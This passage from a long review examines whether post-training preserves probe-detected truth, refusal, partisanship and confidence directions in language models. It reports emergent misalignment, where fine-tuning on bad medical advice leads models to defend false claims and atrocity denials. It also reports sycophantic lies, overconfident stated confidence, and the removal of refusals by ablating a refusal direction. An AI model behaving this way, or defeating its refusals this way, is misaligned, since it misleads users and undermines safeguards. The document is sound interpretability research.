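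In the first row, the same vector classified 81% of the city statements correctly in the base model and 96% in the instruct model, so at least 15% of them changed sides of the threshold. Post-training kept the direction usable but moved many city statements along it, mostly toward the correct side. For this set, the hypothesis that only the readout changed is therefore already false at layer 12.

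If training had shifted every statement's score by the same amount, AUROC would not have changed, but accuracy would have fallen as statements crossed the threshold. The formula has no constant that could absorb such a shift, so the stable accuracies suggest that no large shift occurred at this layer. This holds only if Du and colleagues did not center each model's states on their own mean before scoring them. Centering would hide a shift, and the paper doesn't discuss whether it was done.

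For the steering test, they added t to, or subtracted it from, the hidden states at several consecutive layers and measured the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). The intervention effect is the change in this average divided by the largest possible change. For example, if a model's average for false statements is −0.8, it can rise by at most 1.8, to 1. Raising it to 0.64 is a change of 1.44, which gives an effect of 0.8.

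In the Llama instruct model, the model's own truth direction had effects of 0.62 to 0.88 across the six sets, and the base model's direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.90. Their effects differed by at most 0.04 on any set, and the same was true in the SFT model and Mistral's instruct model. When the Llama instruct model judged the claim that Paris is in China, adding either direction changed its answer from FALSE with a probability of 1.00 to TRUE with a probability of 0.94. Subtracting the direction changed its answer from TRUE to FALSE for the claim that Paris is in France. Mere disruption would probably not change answers both ways. Not every direction carries over this well, however, and in the same study the base model's direction for refusing harmful requests had little effect in the instruct model.

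### The same locations, partly new contents

Du and colleagues also compared where the models store the facts behind these judgments. Their method, causal tracing, uses pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They run a model on the true statement and save its hidden states. Then they run it on the false statement, replacing the hidden state at one layer and one token with the saved version. If the replacement raises log(P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)), the logit margin between the two words, that position carries information the judgment depends on. Repeating the procedure for every layer and token produces a map of these positions.

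In both families, the subject, the object and the last token were the positions that mattered. The Llama base model's maps correlated with those of its descendants at 0.979 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. One set contained facts extracted from the SFT training data, so the agreement also held for facts seen in that training. Mistral's results were similar except for the SFT model on negated Spanish translations. That model gave TRUE an average probability of 78% for false statements, and replacing almost any state seemed to work.

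The correlations probably overstate the agreement. Before computing them, the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, and the many positions that are zero in both maps raise the correlations. Individual positions still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. These maps also show where information is located but not how the network encodes it.

To test the encoding, Du and colleagues moved hidden states between models. States from the base model almost always restored the margin in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed to do so in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the old representations of knowledge and also develops new ones.

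This asymmetry is evidence against the idea that training changed only the later layers. If a hidden state were identical in the two models, inserting the post-trained version into the base model would work, just as inserting the base model's own does. The failures therefore imply that training changed the hidden states at those positions. How much they changed is unclear, because the paper presents these results as heat maps without summary numbers. The base model might also fail to use a state that had changed only in overall size.

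The two findings are compatible because a linear probe responds to only one component of the hidden state, while the later layers respond to many. Training can leave that component intact and change much of the rest.

### How a rotated direction can still classify

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured how far fine-tuning rotated a direction in several models and how much a frozen probe's accuracy changed. The probes detect harmful requests, so their accuracy is not evidence about truth, but the geometry applies to any linear probe.

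Tsatsos fitted a probe on each of four base models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests contain the same alarming words as unsafe ones. Each probe then went unchanged to two descendants. One was the developer's instruct model, and the other was a reasoning model made by distillation, which here means SFT on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger model. (Tsatsos left out checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning because they had barely changed from their base models.)

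The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The frozen probe's AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on types of XSTest prompt it was not trained on, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from another benchmark. The angle did not predict the change in AUROC. Under distillation, directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by comparable amounts, so most of the rotation seems to be general drift.

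A short calculation shows why a turn of this size costs so little. Suppose that the hidden states of the two classes form round clouds of equal spread, and that d is the distance between their centers divided by that spread. Then

AUROC = Φ( d / √2 ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A probe at an angle θ to the line between the centers sees the distance shrink to d · cos θ, while the spread stays the same.

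In the distilled Llama model, a newly fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to d = 2.09. Its direction differed from the frozen probe's by 35.1 degrees, an angle with a cosine of 0.82. If the whole turn counted against the frozen probe, d would fall to 2.09 × 0.82 = 1.71 and AUROC to 0.886, only about 0.04 below the new probe's. The frozen probe actually scored 0.897.

AUROC is even less sensitive to rotation when the classes are well separated. With d = 4, it falls from 0.998 to 0.990 after the direction rotates 35 degrees, and to 0.921 after 60 degrees. So a frozen truth probe's near-perfect score on easy statements can't show that the direction hasn't rotated.

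A direction can also turn without the original difference between the classes shrinking. Suppose the centers of the two classes differ by (1, 0) in the base model and by (1, 0.7) in its successor. The direction has turned by 35 degrees, but for a probe that uses only the first coordinate, the centers are as far apart as before. Training has added a second difference, and a newly fitted probe can use both. Tsatsos's results are consistent with this, since in all eight comparisons the successor's own probe scored higher than the base model's probe had on the base model, by 0.003 to 0.052.

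Angles in a space with thousands of dimensions can mislead in another way, because hidden states vary mostly along a small number of directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes a and b trained on different kinds of truth. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A version weighted by the covariance matrix Σ of the test states,

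aᵀΣb / √( aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb ),

explained 98%. This quantity is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Components along which the states hardly vary affect the angle between two probes but not the scores. For Du and colleagues' question, a low cosine between the base and instruct truth directions would not have shown that the representation was lost, and the transfer accuracies are better evidence than the high cosines they also report.

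### What else the probe could be detecting

A probe's successful transfer does not show that a truth representation survived unless the probe detected truth in the base model. A probe that responded to particular words would also transfer almost perfectly, because both models receive the same text. The standard check for this is to train a classifier on the text alone.

True/false statements of the kind Du and colleagues used are hard to classify from their wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested a classifier that used only the wording of statements and found it close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. After training on city statements and their negations, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.50 on negated Spanish translations, compared with published accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 for probes of two Llama 2 models.

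The transfer of a truth probe is stronger evidence about the network's internal state than the transfer of a sycophancy or harmfulness probe, because text-only classifiers come closer to matching the latter two. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97 for a text-only classifier of sycophantic responses, only 0.01 to 0.08 below those of the activation probes. Tsatsos's harmfulness probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, where the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. On the second benchmark, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text-only classifier 0.64, and the probe's advantage for the Llama model was only 0.03.

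Text-only baselines don't rule out every shortcut. A network could represent that two things belong together, such as Paris and France, without representing whether the sentence about them is true. Negated statements can test for this, because "Paris is not in France" mentions a matching pair but is false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple affirmative statements that classified such statements nearly perfectly from layer 4, but got negated statements almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10. The problem disappeared only in the middle layers. Du and colleagues used layers 12 and 13, which may be deep enough to avoid it, but none of the six sets in their transfer test consists of negated statements.

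The direction might also encode the word the model is about to produce. According to the paper's main text, Du and colleagues fitted it on prompts with four worked examples, each ending in TRUE or FALSE, followed by the test statement and the words "This statement is:". The model computes its answer from the last hidden state of such a prompt. If it answers correctly, the next word is TRUE for every true statement, so a probe could succeed by detecting that word. The probe's transfer would then show only that both models encode the upcoming answer TRUE in the same way.

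According to an appendix, however, they fitted the direction on bare statements and used the four examples only for steering. If the appendix is right, the model was not about to answer TRUE or FALSE when they recorded its states, and the direction's ability to flip answers in a different kind of prompt is stronger evidence that it concerns truth.

Collecting more correct answers wouldn't settle the matter because, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out, a probe fitted where a model answers truthfully can't distinguish the correct answer from the model's output. The paper summarizes earlier work on fine-tuned models that answered untruthfully in some contexts. In those contexts, probes in middle layers usually matched the correct answer, while probes in later layers sometimes matched the output. This favors the truth interpretation for layers 12 and 13, although the models and training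 were different.

Du and colleagues excluded the Mistral SFT model from the transfer test because it performed at the level of random guessing on these datasets. They may mean that its answers were at chance, in which case a working frozen probe would have been strong evidence for a change in the readout. If they instead mean that its probes were at chance, the model is an exception to the general pattern of transfer.

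### Transfer beyond true/false statements

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, probed models on text that did not ask for an answer. They first asked Gemma 2 and Yi base models for numerical attributes of countries, occupations, political figures and invented names. They then fitted a linear regression to predict each answer from the base model's hidden state after the neutral text "This document describes" and the name. They applied this probe to the instruct model's hidden states and compared its predictions with the answers the instruct model gave once they had bypassed its refusals.

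For many attributes, the base probe predicted those answers about as well as a probe trained on the instruct model. It did much worse on some, especially for political figures and invented names, but the instruct model's probe was often poor on these too. The labels are the models' answers, not facts, and many of the questions have no reliable answer. The experiment therefore shows that some of a base model's numerical associations persist through post-training, whether or not they are accurate.

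Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested harder factual questions in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, using TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. From 50 labeled questions, they computed the average difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers, then used this correctness direction to choose among four options on other questions. Four base models were right 28% to 29% of the time, close to chance, when their answer was taken to be the option with the highest average token log-probability. Choosing by the correctness direction instead raised accuracy to between 70% and 75%. Part of the gain could come from learning what correct answers on this benchmark tend to sound like, since the labeled examples came from the same source.

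Armstrong and colleagues fitted a linear map from one model's hidden states to the other's on unlabeled prompts, then used it to carry the base direction into the instruct model. They measured recovery, the share of the target model's own improvement that the carried direction reproduces. From a base model to its own instruct version, recovery on TruthfulQA averaged 85% with a map fitted on ordinary questions, and 99% when the map's training data also included unlabeled answer options of the kind being tested. Random directions carried through the ordinary map gave no improvement. These averages cover four pairs of models and one random seed.

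The result is weaker evidence of preservation than it looks, because a linear map can undo a rotation. Armstrong and colleagues also mapped the same base directions into instruct models that did not descend from those base models, and recovery was 72% with the first map and 97% with the second. The correctness information is linearly available in all of these models, but near-complete recovery after such mapping can't show that post-training left the original direction in place.

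Which parts of the network carry such information seems to depend on ancestry. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units within an attention step, to tell truthful answers from hallucinated ones, and scored each head by its probe's accuracy. The scores of language models and their multimodal descendants correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98. When the researchers probed the models on different datasets, the correlation was still 0.51 to 0.64 within the Vicuna family but only 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral 7B. The attention weights had also changed very little within the family. However, these probes test whether an answer fits a given text or image, not whether it agrees with facts stored in the model. Vicuna is also itself a fine-tuned version of Llama 2.

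### Which training and which claims

None of these transfer experiments isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Llama's instruct model went through both SFT and RLHF, and the Tulu model is not an intermediate stage of it, so differences between the two models also reflect different training examples. The instruct results do show that SFT and RLHF together left the truth direction usable for simple statements.

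Simple statements are also where we would least expect a change. Raters and reward models are unlikely to favor the claim that a tuna is a mammal. The labels are only true or false, so a probe can classify such claims correctly without showing whether distances along its direction still separate a claim that deserves a probability of 60% from one that deserves 90%. Calibration depends on that finer distinction. Du and colleagues found almost no change in the entropy neurons, but they did not identify what causes the instruct models' different confidence.

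When post-training rewards a particular kind of falsehood, truth probes can become worse at detecting it. Ying and colleagues tested probes on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They fitted new probes to each model on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, then applied them to the lies. These probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Probes also trained on sycophantic examples still detected the lies in the 70B chat model. Its hidden states therefore still distinguished the lies from honest answers, but mostly along directions that probes fitted to ordinary statements miss.

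## Fine-tuning that does move internal representations

Du and colleagues found that a truth direction taken from base models still worked in post-trained models, but a direction for refusing harmful requests mostly did not. Other researchers have found cases where fine-tuning moves particular claims along a truth direction, and where post-training seems to reduce variation along a political one. These findings limit how far the truth-probe results generalize, and each suggests a different way a model's internal uncertainty could change.

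### A refusal direction that stops working

To find a refusal direction, Du and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for 128 ordinary instructions from the average for 128 harmful requests. They did this at every layer and token position and kept the most effective vector, r. Adding r to the hidden states should make a model refuse harmless requests. To stop refusals, they ablated the direction, which means removing the component of every hidden state that lies along it:

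h ← h − (r̂ · h) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. They then counted how many of 100 responses opened with a phrase such as "I can't".

| Refusal rate, Llama 3.1 8B | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, no intervention | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, model's own direction ablated | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, base direction ablated | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless requests, no intervention | 1% | 1% | 0% |
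| Harmless, model's own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, base direction added | 59% | 85% | 8% |

The instruct model's refusals depend almost entirely on its own direction, not the base model's, and the two directions have very low cosine similarity.

The evidence from the SFT model is less clear. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, so its later layers still respond to that direction. Ablating the base direction did not reduce its refusals of harmful requests, but ablating its own direction didn't reduce them much either. Its refusals evidently don't depend on any single direction that this method can find.

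The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and ablating its own refusal direction lowered that rate by 4 percentage points. Post-training therefore seems to have built most of the refusal mechanism, whereas the truth direction already worked well in the base model.

The instruct model may still recognize harmful requests the way the base model does, even though its refusal direction has changed. In the same pair of Llama models, the frozen harmfulness probe that Tsatsos tested had an AUROC of 0.908 on the base model and 0.925 on the instruct model. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts had turned by only 24 degrees (a cosine of 0.91). The two studies' cosines aren't directly comparable because they used different prompts, layers and token positions. But both results are consistent with the instruct model representing harmful requests much as the base model did, while a different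 direction now triggers the refusal.

The SFT model was not trained with reinforcement learning, and it seems the instruct model wasn't either. Meta's model card for the instruct model mentions RLHF, but *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) notes that Meta actually used several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling (generating several answers and training on the best) and DPO. The truth-probe results for the same instruct model are therefore also evidence about supervised and preference training without a reinforcement learning loop.

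The refusal direction a model learns depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) to refuse harmful requests, using three methods: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training that needs no reference model. In every model family, each method produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The ordinary SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the direction from SFT with reasoning.

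Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences to the training objective. Resampling the prompts gave nearly the same directions in most layers, so measurement noise is an unlikely explanation. However, the training data also differed. ORPO requires pairs of good and bad answers, so its training set contained 11,179 prompts instead of the 20,000 used for SFT, and the reasoning was extra text to learn from. The study also left out methods that generate new answers during training, including the usual forms of reinforcement learning.

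The reinforcement learning checkpoints that Tsatsos left out can't fill this gap, because their activations are almost identical to those of their base models. On the same prompts, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models.

The refusal case suggests that uncertainty may also involve both information the base model already uses and behavior that post-training introduces. Representing which claims are true and which answer it is about to give can help a base model predict text. An assistant's habit of saying "I'm not sure", or of declining to answer when it might be wrong, is more like refusal, which post-training introduces. Post-training could therefore change a stated-confidence direction a great deal while leaving a correctness direction largely intact. This is an analogy, though, since neither Du and colleagues nor Nguyen and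 colleagues measured a confidence direction.

### Role-play and emergent misalignment

Training a model to assert falsehoods is a more direct test of whether fine-tuning changes its representation of truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares several such training methods, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. That model is already post-trained, so the results show the effect of further fine-tuning.

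Their role-play experiments used 15 characters, including Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false ones on similar topics that the character would have rejected. If training simply raised the probe's score for all falsehoods, scores would rise for both sets.

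They induced the characters by prompting, by SFT on 300 answers written in character, and by a deeper procedure called Open Character Training. Open Character Training uses DPO to train the model toward a written description of the character, then SFT on self-descriptions in the character's voice. For comparison, they produced emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Their main version used SFT on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice.

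The truth probes were logistic regressions fitted to 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's statements. Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the probes' scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The lift is how much training raises the score of a set of false statements on this scale.

Prompting changed the model's output much more than the probe's scores. When a prompt described the character, the model claimed the character's identity in every test response. The probe's scores moved away from the true side both for falsehoods the character would have believed and for other falsehoods, but they moved less for the character's beliefs.

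The fine-tuned models differed more. Sturgeon and colleagues also presented a false claim as the model's own statement, then either challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Further training of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Type of training | Headline lift | Lift beyond control statements, layer 56 | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
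|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | SFT | 0.05 | Within 0.04 of zero | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | DPO, then SFT | 0.12 | 0.20 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | SFT | 0.28 | 0.27 | 56% | 82% |

The layer 56 figures give a better comparison than the headline lifts, which come from layer 30 for character training and layer 56 for emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe fitted on plain text was at chance on chat-formatted statements in layers 24 to 30 of this model, but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. At that layer, the gap between character training and emergent misalignment is much smaller than in the headline figures, but role-play SFT still has almost no effect.

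Emergent misalignment raised the probe's scores for some claims much more than for others. On a scale where the average false statement and the average true one are 1 apart, scores rose by 0.29 for denials of historical atrocities, 0.27 for praise of the people responsible for them, 0.16 for conspiracy theories and only 0.01 for ordinary factual errors. The training data were about medicine, so the change extended well beyond their subject. But even the largest rise was less than a third of the distance between the two averages. Some of the statements, such as the claim that Hitler was a visionary leader, also express praise as much as fact, so the probe may partly be detecting a change in attitude.

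The behavioral tests distinguish these topics less clearly than the probes do. The misaligned models defended false claims in every category, including the ordinary factual errors whose probe scores had hardly moved. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as a general reluctance to abandon earlier statements, so the 56% is not good evidence that the model treats those claims as true internally.

The truth direction also rotated. At layer 56, the cosine between the directions before and after training was 0.58 for emergent misalignment (0.49 in Qwen3 8B and 0.35 in Qwen2.5 14B). For role-play SFT, Sturgeon and colleagues report 0.97 at layer 30 but an average of 0.82 at layer 56. Character training rotated the direction most, to an average cosine of 0.40, but produced a smaller lift than emergent misalignment. The amount of rotation is therefore a poor predictor of how far claims move along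 the direction.

Because of the rotation, Sturgeon and colleagues refitted the probe on each fine-tuned model. A refitted probe could show a lift just because it measures something different, so they repeated the comparison with the original probe and scale. The lift for atrocity denial was 0.48 with the original probe, compared with 0.29 with the refitted one. The hidden states had therefore moved along the original truth direction, as in hypothesis 2, with some of the reorganization described in hypothesis 3.

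All of this happened without reinforcement learning, and what the examples taught mattered more than the training algorithm or the number of examples. Role-play and emergent misalignment both used SFT, yet had different results. To rule out the amount of training as the explanation, Sturgeon and colleagues trained another model on 7,049 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, with the same settings as for the bad medical advice. Its lift was 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the misaligned model in that comparison.

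If training moved claims about one topic in this way, the model's internal estimate for those claims would change along with its answers. An offset or a temperature fitted to all claims could not undo this change. Subtracting 0.29 from every score, for example, would correct the average score for atrocity denials but distort the scores for ordinary facts. Heavier training can also add a shift shared by all claims. When Sturgeon and colleagues combined three harmful datasets, the lift on historical topics rose to 0.51, but part of the increase also appeared in the control statements.

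### Compression along a political direction

A direction can also remain in place while the differences along it shrink, as Tam reports for political partisanship in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe is a logistic regression fitted to the instruct model's layer 18 hidden states for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. It separates Republicans' tweets from Democrats' with an AUROC of 0.935. A positive score means that a text resembles the Republican tweets, and a negative score the Democratic ones.

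Tam then scored 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", in both models.

| Partisan score on 84 prompts | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The base model's continuations often took a side, while the instruct model listed arguments from several perspectives. The base model's highest score, for a prompt about the conservative Heritage Foundation, is an outlier, but without it the standard deviation of the base model's scores would still be about 0.20.

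A truth probe might give three claims scores of 2, 0 and −2, which correspond to probabilities of 88%, 50% and 12%. If the representation survives training unchanged, the scores stay the same. If training erases it, all three claims get the same score and their order can't be recovered. If training compresses it, the scores shrink but keep their order. Multiplying them by 0.3, roughly the ratio of Tam's two standard deviations, gives 0.6, 0 and −0.6, or 65%, 50% and 35%. Dividing the new scores by 0.3 restores the original probabilities.

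Rescaling works only if the noise shrinks along with the signal. Suppose the average scores of true and false claims are three standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. If compression shrinks everything equally, AUROC stays at 0.98. If it shrinks the distance between the averages to 30% of its original size but leaves the spread within each group unchanged, AUROC falls to 0.74, and rescaling can't raise it. The width of the score distribution doesn't show which has happened.

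Tam's comparison is also limited because the probe comes from the instruct model. Tam cautions that the base model's scores therefore can't be interpreted as partisan positions. The base model's states might vary along this direction for reasons unrelated to politics. The prompt format could also make the instruct model's scores more alike. That model's responses read like chat answers, so its prompts may have ended with the fixed tokens of the chat template, in which case every prompt would have been read at the same closing token.

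Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure intact and cut its connection to the output, but the evidence also shows changes before the readout. Tam trained a sparse autoencoder, which describes each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and picked out five features linked to political positions. These features were active on some prompts in the base model but on none in the instruct model. Across all prompts, the base model used 706 different features at layer 18 and the instruct model used 244, so the instruct model was already processing the same sentences differently at that layer.

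In a steering test, Tam added political features to the hidden states of both models. The base model's text became partisan and the instruct model's stayed balanced, which suggests that the instruct model's later layers respond less to these features. Those layers still have some sensitivity to the probe direction, since in earlier work Tam had reversed the instruct model's political stance by steering along the full direction. The partisan score moved by the same amount in both models, but this is less informative than the generated text because adding a vector v always changes the score by v's dot product with the probe direction.

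The training here was again SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, and it plausibly rewarded the balanced answers. Training that similarly favored one uniform tone of confidence could compress a model's internal signal for its own reliability. A refitted probe might then rank answers as well as before, even though the later layers received a much smaller difference between likely and doubtful answers. To detect this, researchers would need to compare the spread of scores and the noise within each group, as well as AUROC, on the same questions before and after training.

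## Probes for a model's confidence in its own answers

The truth probes in the previous sections classify statements that a researcher supplies, whereas a model's uncertainty is about whether its own answer is right. A model could represent "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true and still have no usable estimate of how likely it is to solve a given algebra problem. Evidence that a truth direction survives post-training is therefore not evidence that the model keeps a direction for the correctness of its own answers.

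Correctness is also harder to compare before and after training because the labels for a correctness probe depend on the model's answers. A truth probe's labels stay the same, since "an otter is a mammal" is true regardless of the model. If post-training teaches a model to solve problems that its base model got wrong, a frozen correctness probe may keep predicting the base model's failures, and its AUROC will fall even if the old signal is intact. A fair comparison uses the same questions for both models, labels each model's own answers, and includes a refit probe.

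The confidence a model states in words is another separate measure. If a model states 90% for every answer, its stated confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, even if its hidden states distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Correctness and stated confidence in a base model

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied both quantities in the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They used questions from the benchmarks MATH, MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem. Another asked only for a rating, from 0 to 100, of how confident it was that it could solve the problem. A joint prompt asked for the rating and then the solution. For each prompt, they took the hidden state at the last token, before the model had written anything.

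Each question's accuracy was the fraction of 50 sampled answers that were right. The probe was a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalizes large weights) fitted to predict this accuracy from the hidden state. In the Qwen base model, the probe's score at layer 21 had a 0.80 correlation with accuracy. The average scores for right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91 if both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. The prompt didn't mention confidence, so the signal doesn't depend on asking the model how confident it is.

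The correlation shows only that the score rises with accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this information well calibrated, but they had to fit a further curve to turn the scores into calibrated probabilities. Because the probe runs on the question before the model answers, it estimates how hard the question is for the model and can't identify which of the 50 answers will be correct. Some of that difficulty may be visible in the problem's wording, and Miao and Ungar report no text-only classifier for comparison.

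A second probe, fitted to hidden states from the rating prompt, predicted the confidence score the model would state. It explained up to 85% of the variance on test questions, compared with 55% for the correctness probe. The weight vectors of the two probes had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Comparing only one vector per probe could miss a larger shared structure, so Miao and Ungar also extracted ten directions for correctness and ten for stated confidence. The stated-confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance after they removed the correctness directions, and the correctness probe kept 72% to 96% after they removed the stated-confidence directions.

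They conclude that the model has information about when it is likely to be wrong but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. This seems right for a base model, but the near-zero cosine is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Two probes that accurately predict two weakly related quantities must give weakly related scores, whatever the mechanism, and stated confidence often has almost no relation to accuracy. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.04 in models not yet trained to estimate their own accuracy. The important result is that the correctness probe works even though stated confidence is so uninformative.

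Probes can also outperform a model's stated confidence after it has answered. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), probes trained on a model's own answers predicted whether the model would successfully correct an easily recognized wrong answer substituted for its own, with an AUROC of 0.82. The model's stated confidence predicted this barely better than chance.

Miao and Ungar found the gap in a base model, so post-training didn't create it. Their abstract describes the separation as consistent across three models and four datasets, but they present probe results only from the Qwen base model.

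Miao and Ungar also report that the relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions reverses under the joint prompt. For this comparison, they computed the confidence direction by subtracting the mean hidden state for low-confidence cases from the mean for high-confidence cases, and they computed the accuracy direction the same way. With the rating prompt, the cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it was negative throughout and reached −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem disrupts the assessment of confidence.

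Reasoning can't be the direct cause, though. The joint prompt asks for the rating first, and the hidden states come from the end of the prompt, before the model has started to reason. The rating prompt also ends at "Confidence:", where the model is about to write a number, whereas the joint prompt ends with instructions on how to format the final answer.

The reversal could also reflect which questions fall into each group. If the joint prompt leads the model to give higher ratings to problems it usually gets wrong, the high-confidence group will consist mostly of hard problems, and the two differences will have opposite signs for that reason alone. The result still suggests that the relationship between stated confidence and accuracy depends heavily on the prompt.

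### Steering the instruct models

Miao and Ungar then asked whether the base model's stated-confidence direction still works in the instruct model. To build a steering vector, they used 11 versions of the rating prompt, most with a note that encouraged low, moderate or high confidence. One told the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities. For each question, they averaged the hidden states from versions where the model stated more than 75%, and subtracted the average from versions where it stated less than 25%. The mean of these differences over all questions is the vector v. While the model wrote its rating, they changed its hidden states by

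h ← h + α n v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1, n is the average length of a hidden state at that layer, and α sets the strength. At α = 0.75, the added vector is three quarters as long as a typical hidden state, which is a large change. The table gives the average stated confidence, in percent, at each strength.

| Strength α | Llama 3.1 8B base, on MATH | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
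|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 18.2 | 11.4 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| −0.50 | 29.3 | 39.2 | 75.5 | 46.7 |
| −0.25 | 37.4 | 85.8 | 86.5 | 50.0 |
| 0 | 45.3 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 63.2 |
| 0.25 | 55.1 | 92.3 | 90.3 | 80.5 |
| 0.50 | 71.4 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 86.6 |
| 0.75 | 85.8 | 95.8 | 98.6 | 90.2 |

The base vectors moved stated confidence in all three instruct models. In Llama, stated confidence ranged from 11.4% to 95.8%, but nearly all of the movement was downward because the unsteered model already stated 87.8%. Steering by −0.25 lowered its confidence by only 2 points, compared with 8 in the base model. Miao and Ungar don't report a control using a random vector of the same length. The movement in both directions is evidence that the vectors did more than disrupt the models, but disruption could still account for some of the large drops.

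It's also unclear exactly what v represents. The framing of the prompt varies within a question, so comparing states within a question doesn't control for framing, although Miao and Ungar write that it does. The vector could therefore partly encode an instruction to be cautious, which an instruct model would be expected to respond to.

They infer from the transfer that instruct models may be overconfident because the models fail to read out a signal that survived post-training. This conclusion depends on the correctness signal, but v is a vector for stated confidence, and they measured the two directions as almost unrelated in the base model. The steering results show that the instruct model's later layers still turn v into higher or lower stated confidence. An instruct model with no correctness signal left could produce the same results.

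No experiment in the paper probes correctness in an instruct model. The methods description lists both versions of every model, but the instruct versions appear only in the steering test. Miao and Ungar used the correctness probe to set α separately for each question, so that a model would state the probe's estimate of its accuracy. This reduced calibration error on MATH from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. But the results are labeled with the names of the base models, and steering here only passes the probe's estimate to the output, so the improvement is evidence about the probe in those models and doesn't show what post-training does to the signal.

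### The components that write a high number

Instruct models' stated confidence also has little connection to the probabilities they assign to their answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a weak positive association between the two in base models and a correlation of −0.005 in instruction-tuned ones. Both measures cluster near the top of their range in the instruction-tuned models, which leaves little variation to correlate. ("Internal" in that title refers to logits, not to hidden states.)

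Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that produce these high confidence ratings. They studied the instruct versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. Just before the model wrote its rating, they subtracted the average logit of six low numbers, such as 10 and 20, from that of six high numbers, such as 85 and 90. This confidence gap closely tracked changes in the rating the model then gave.

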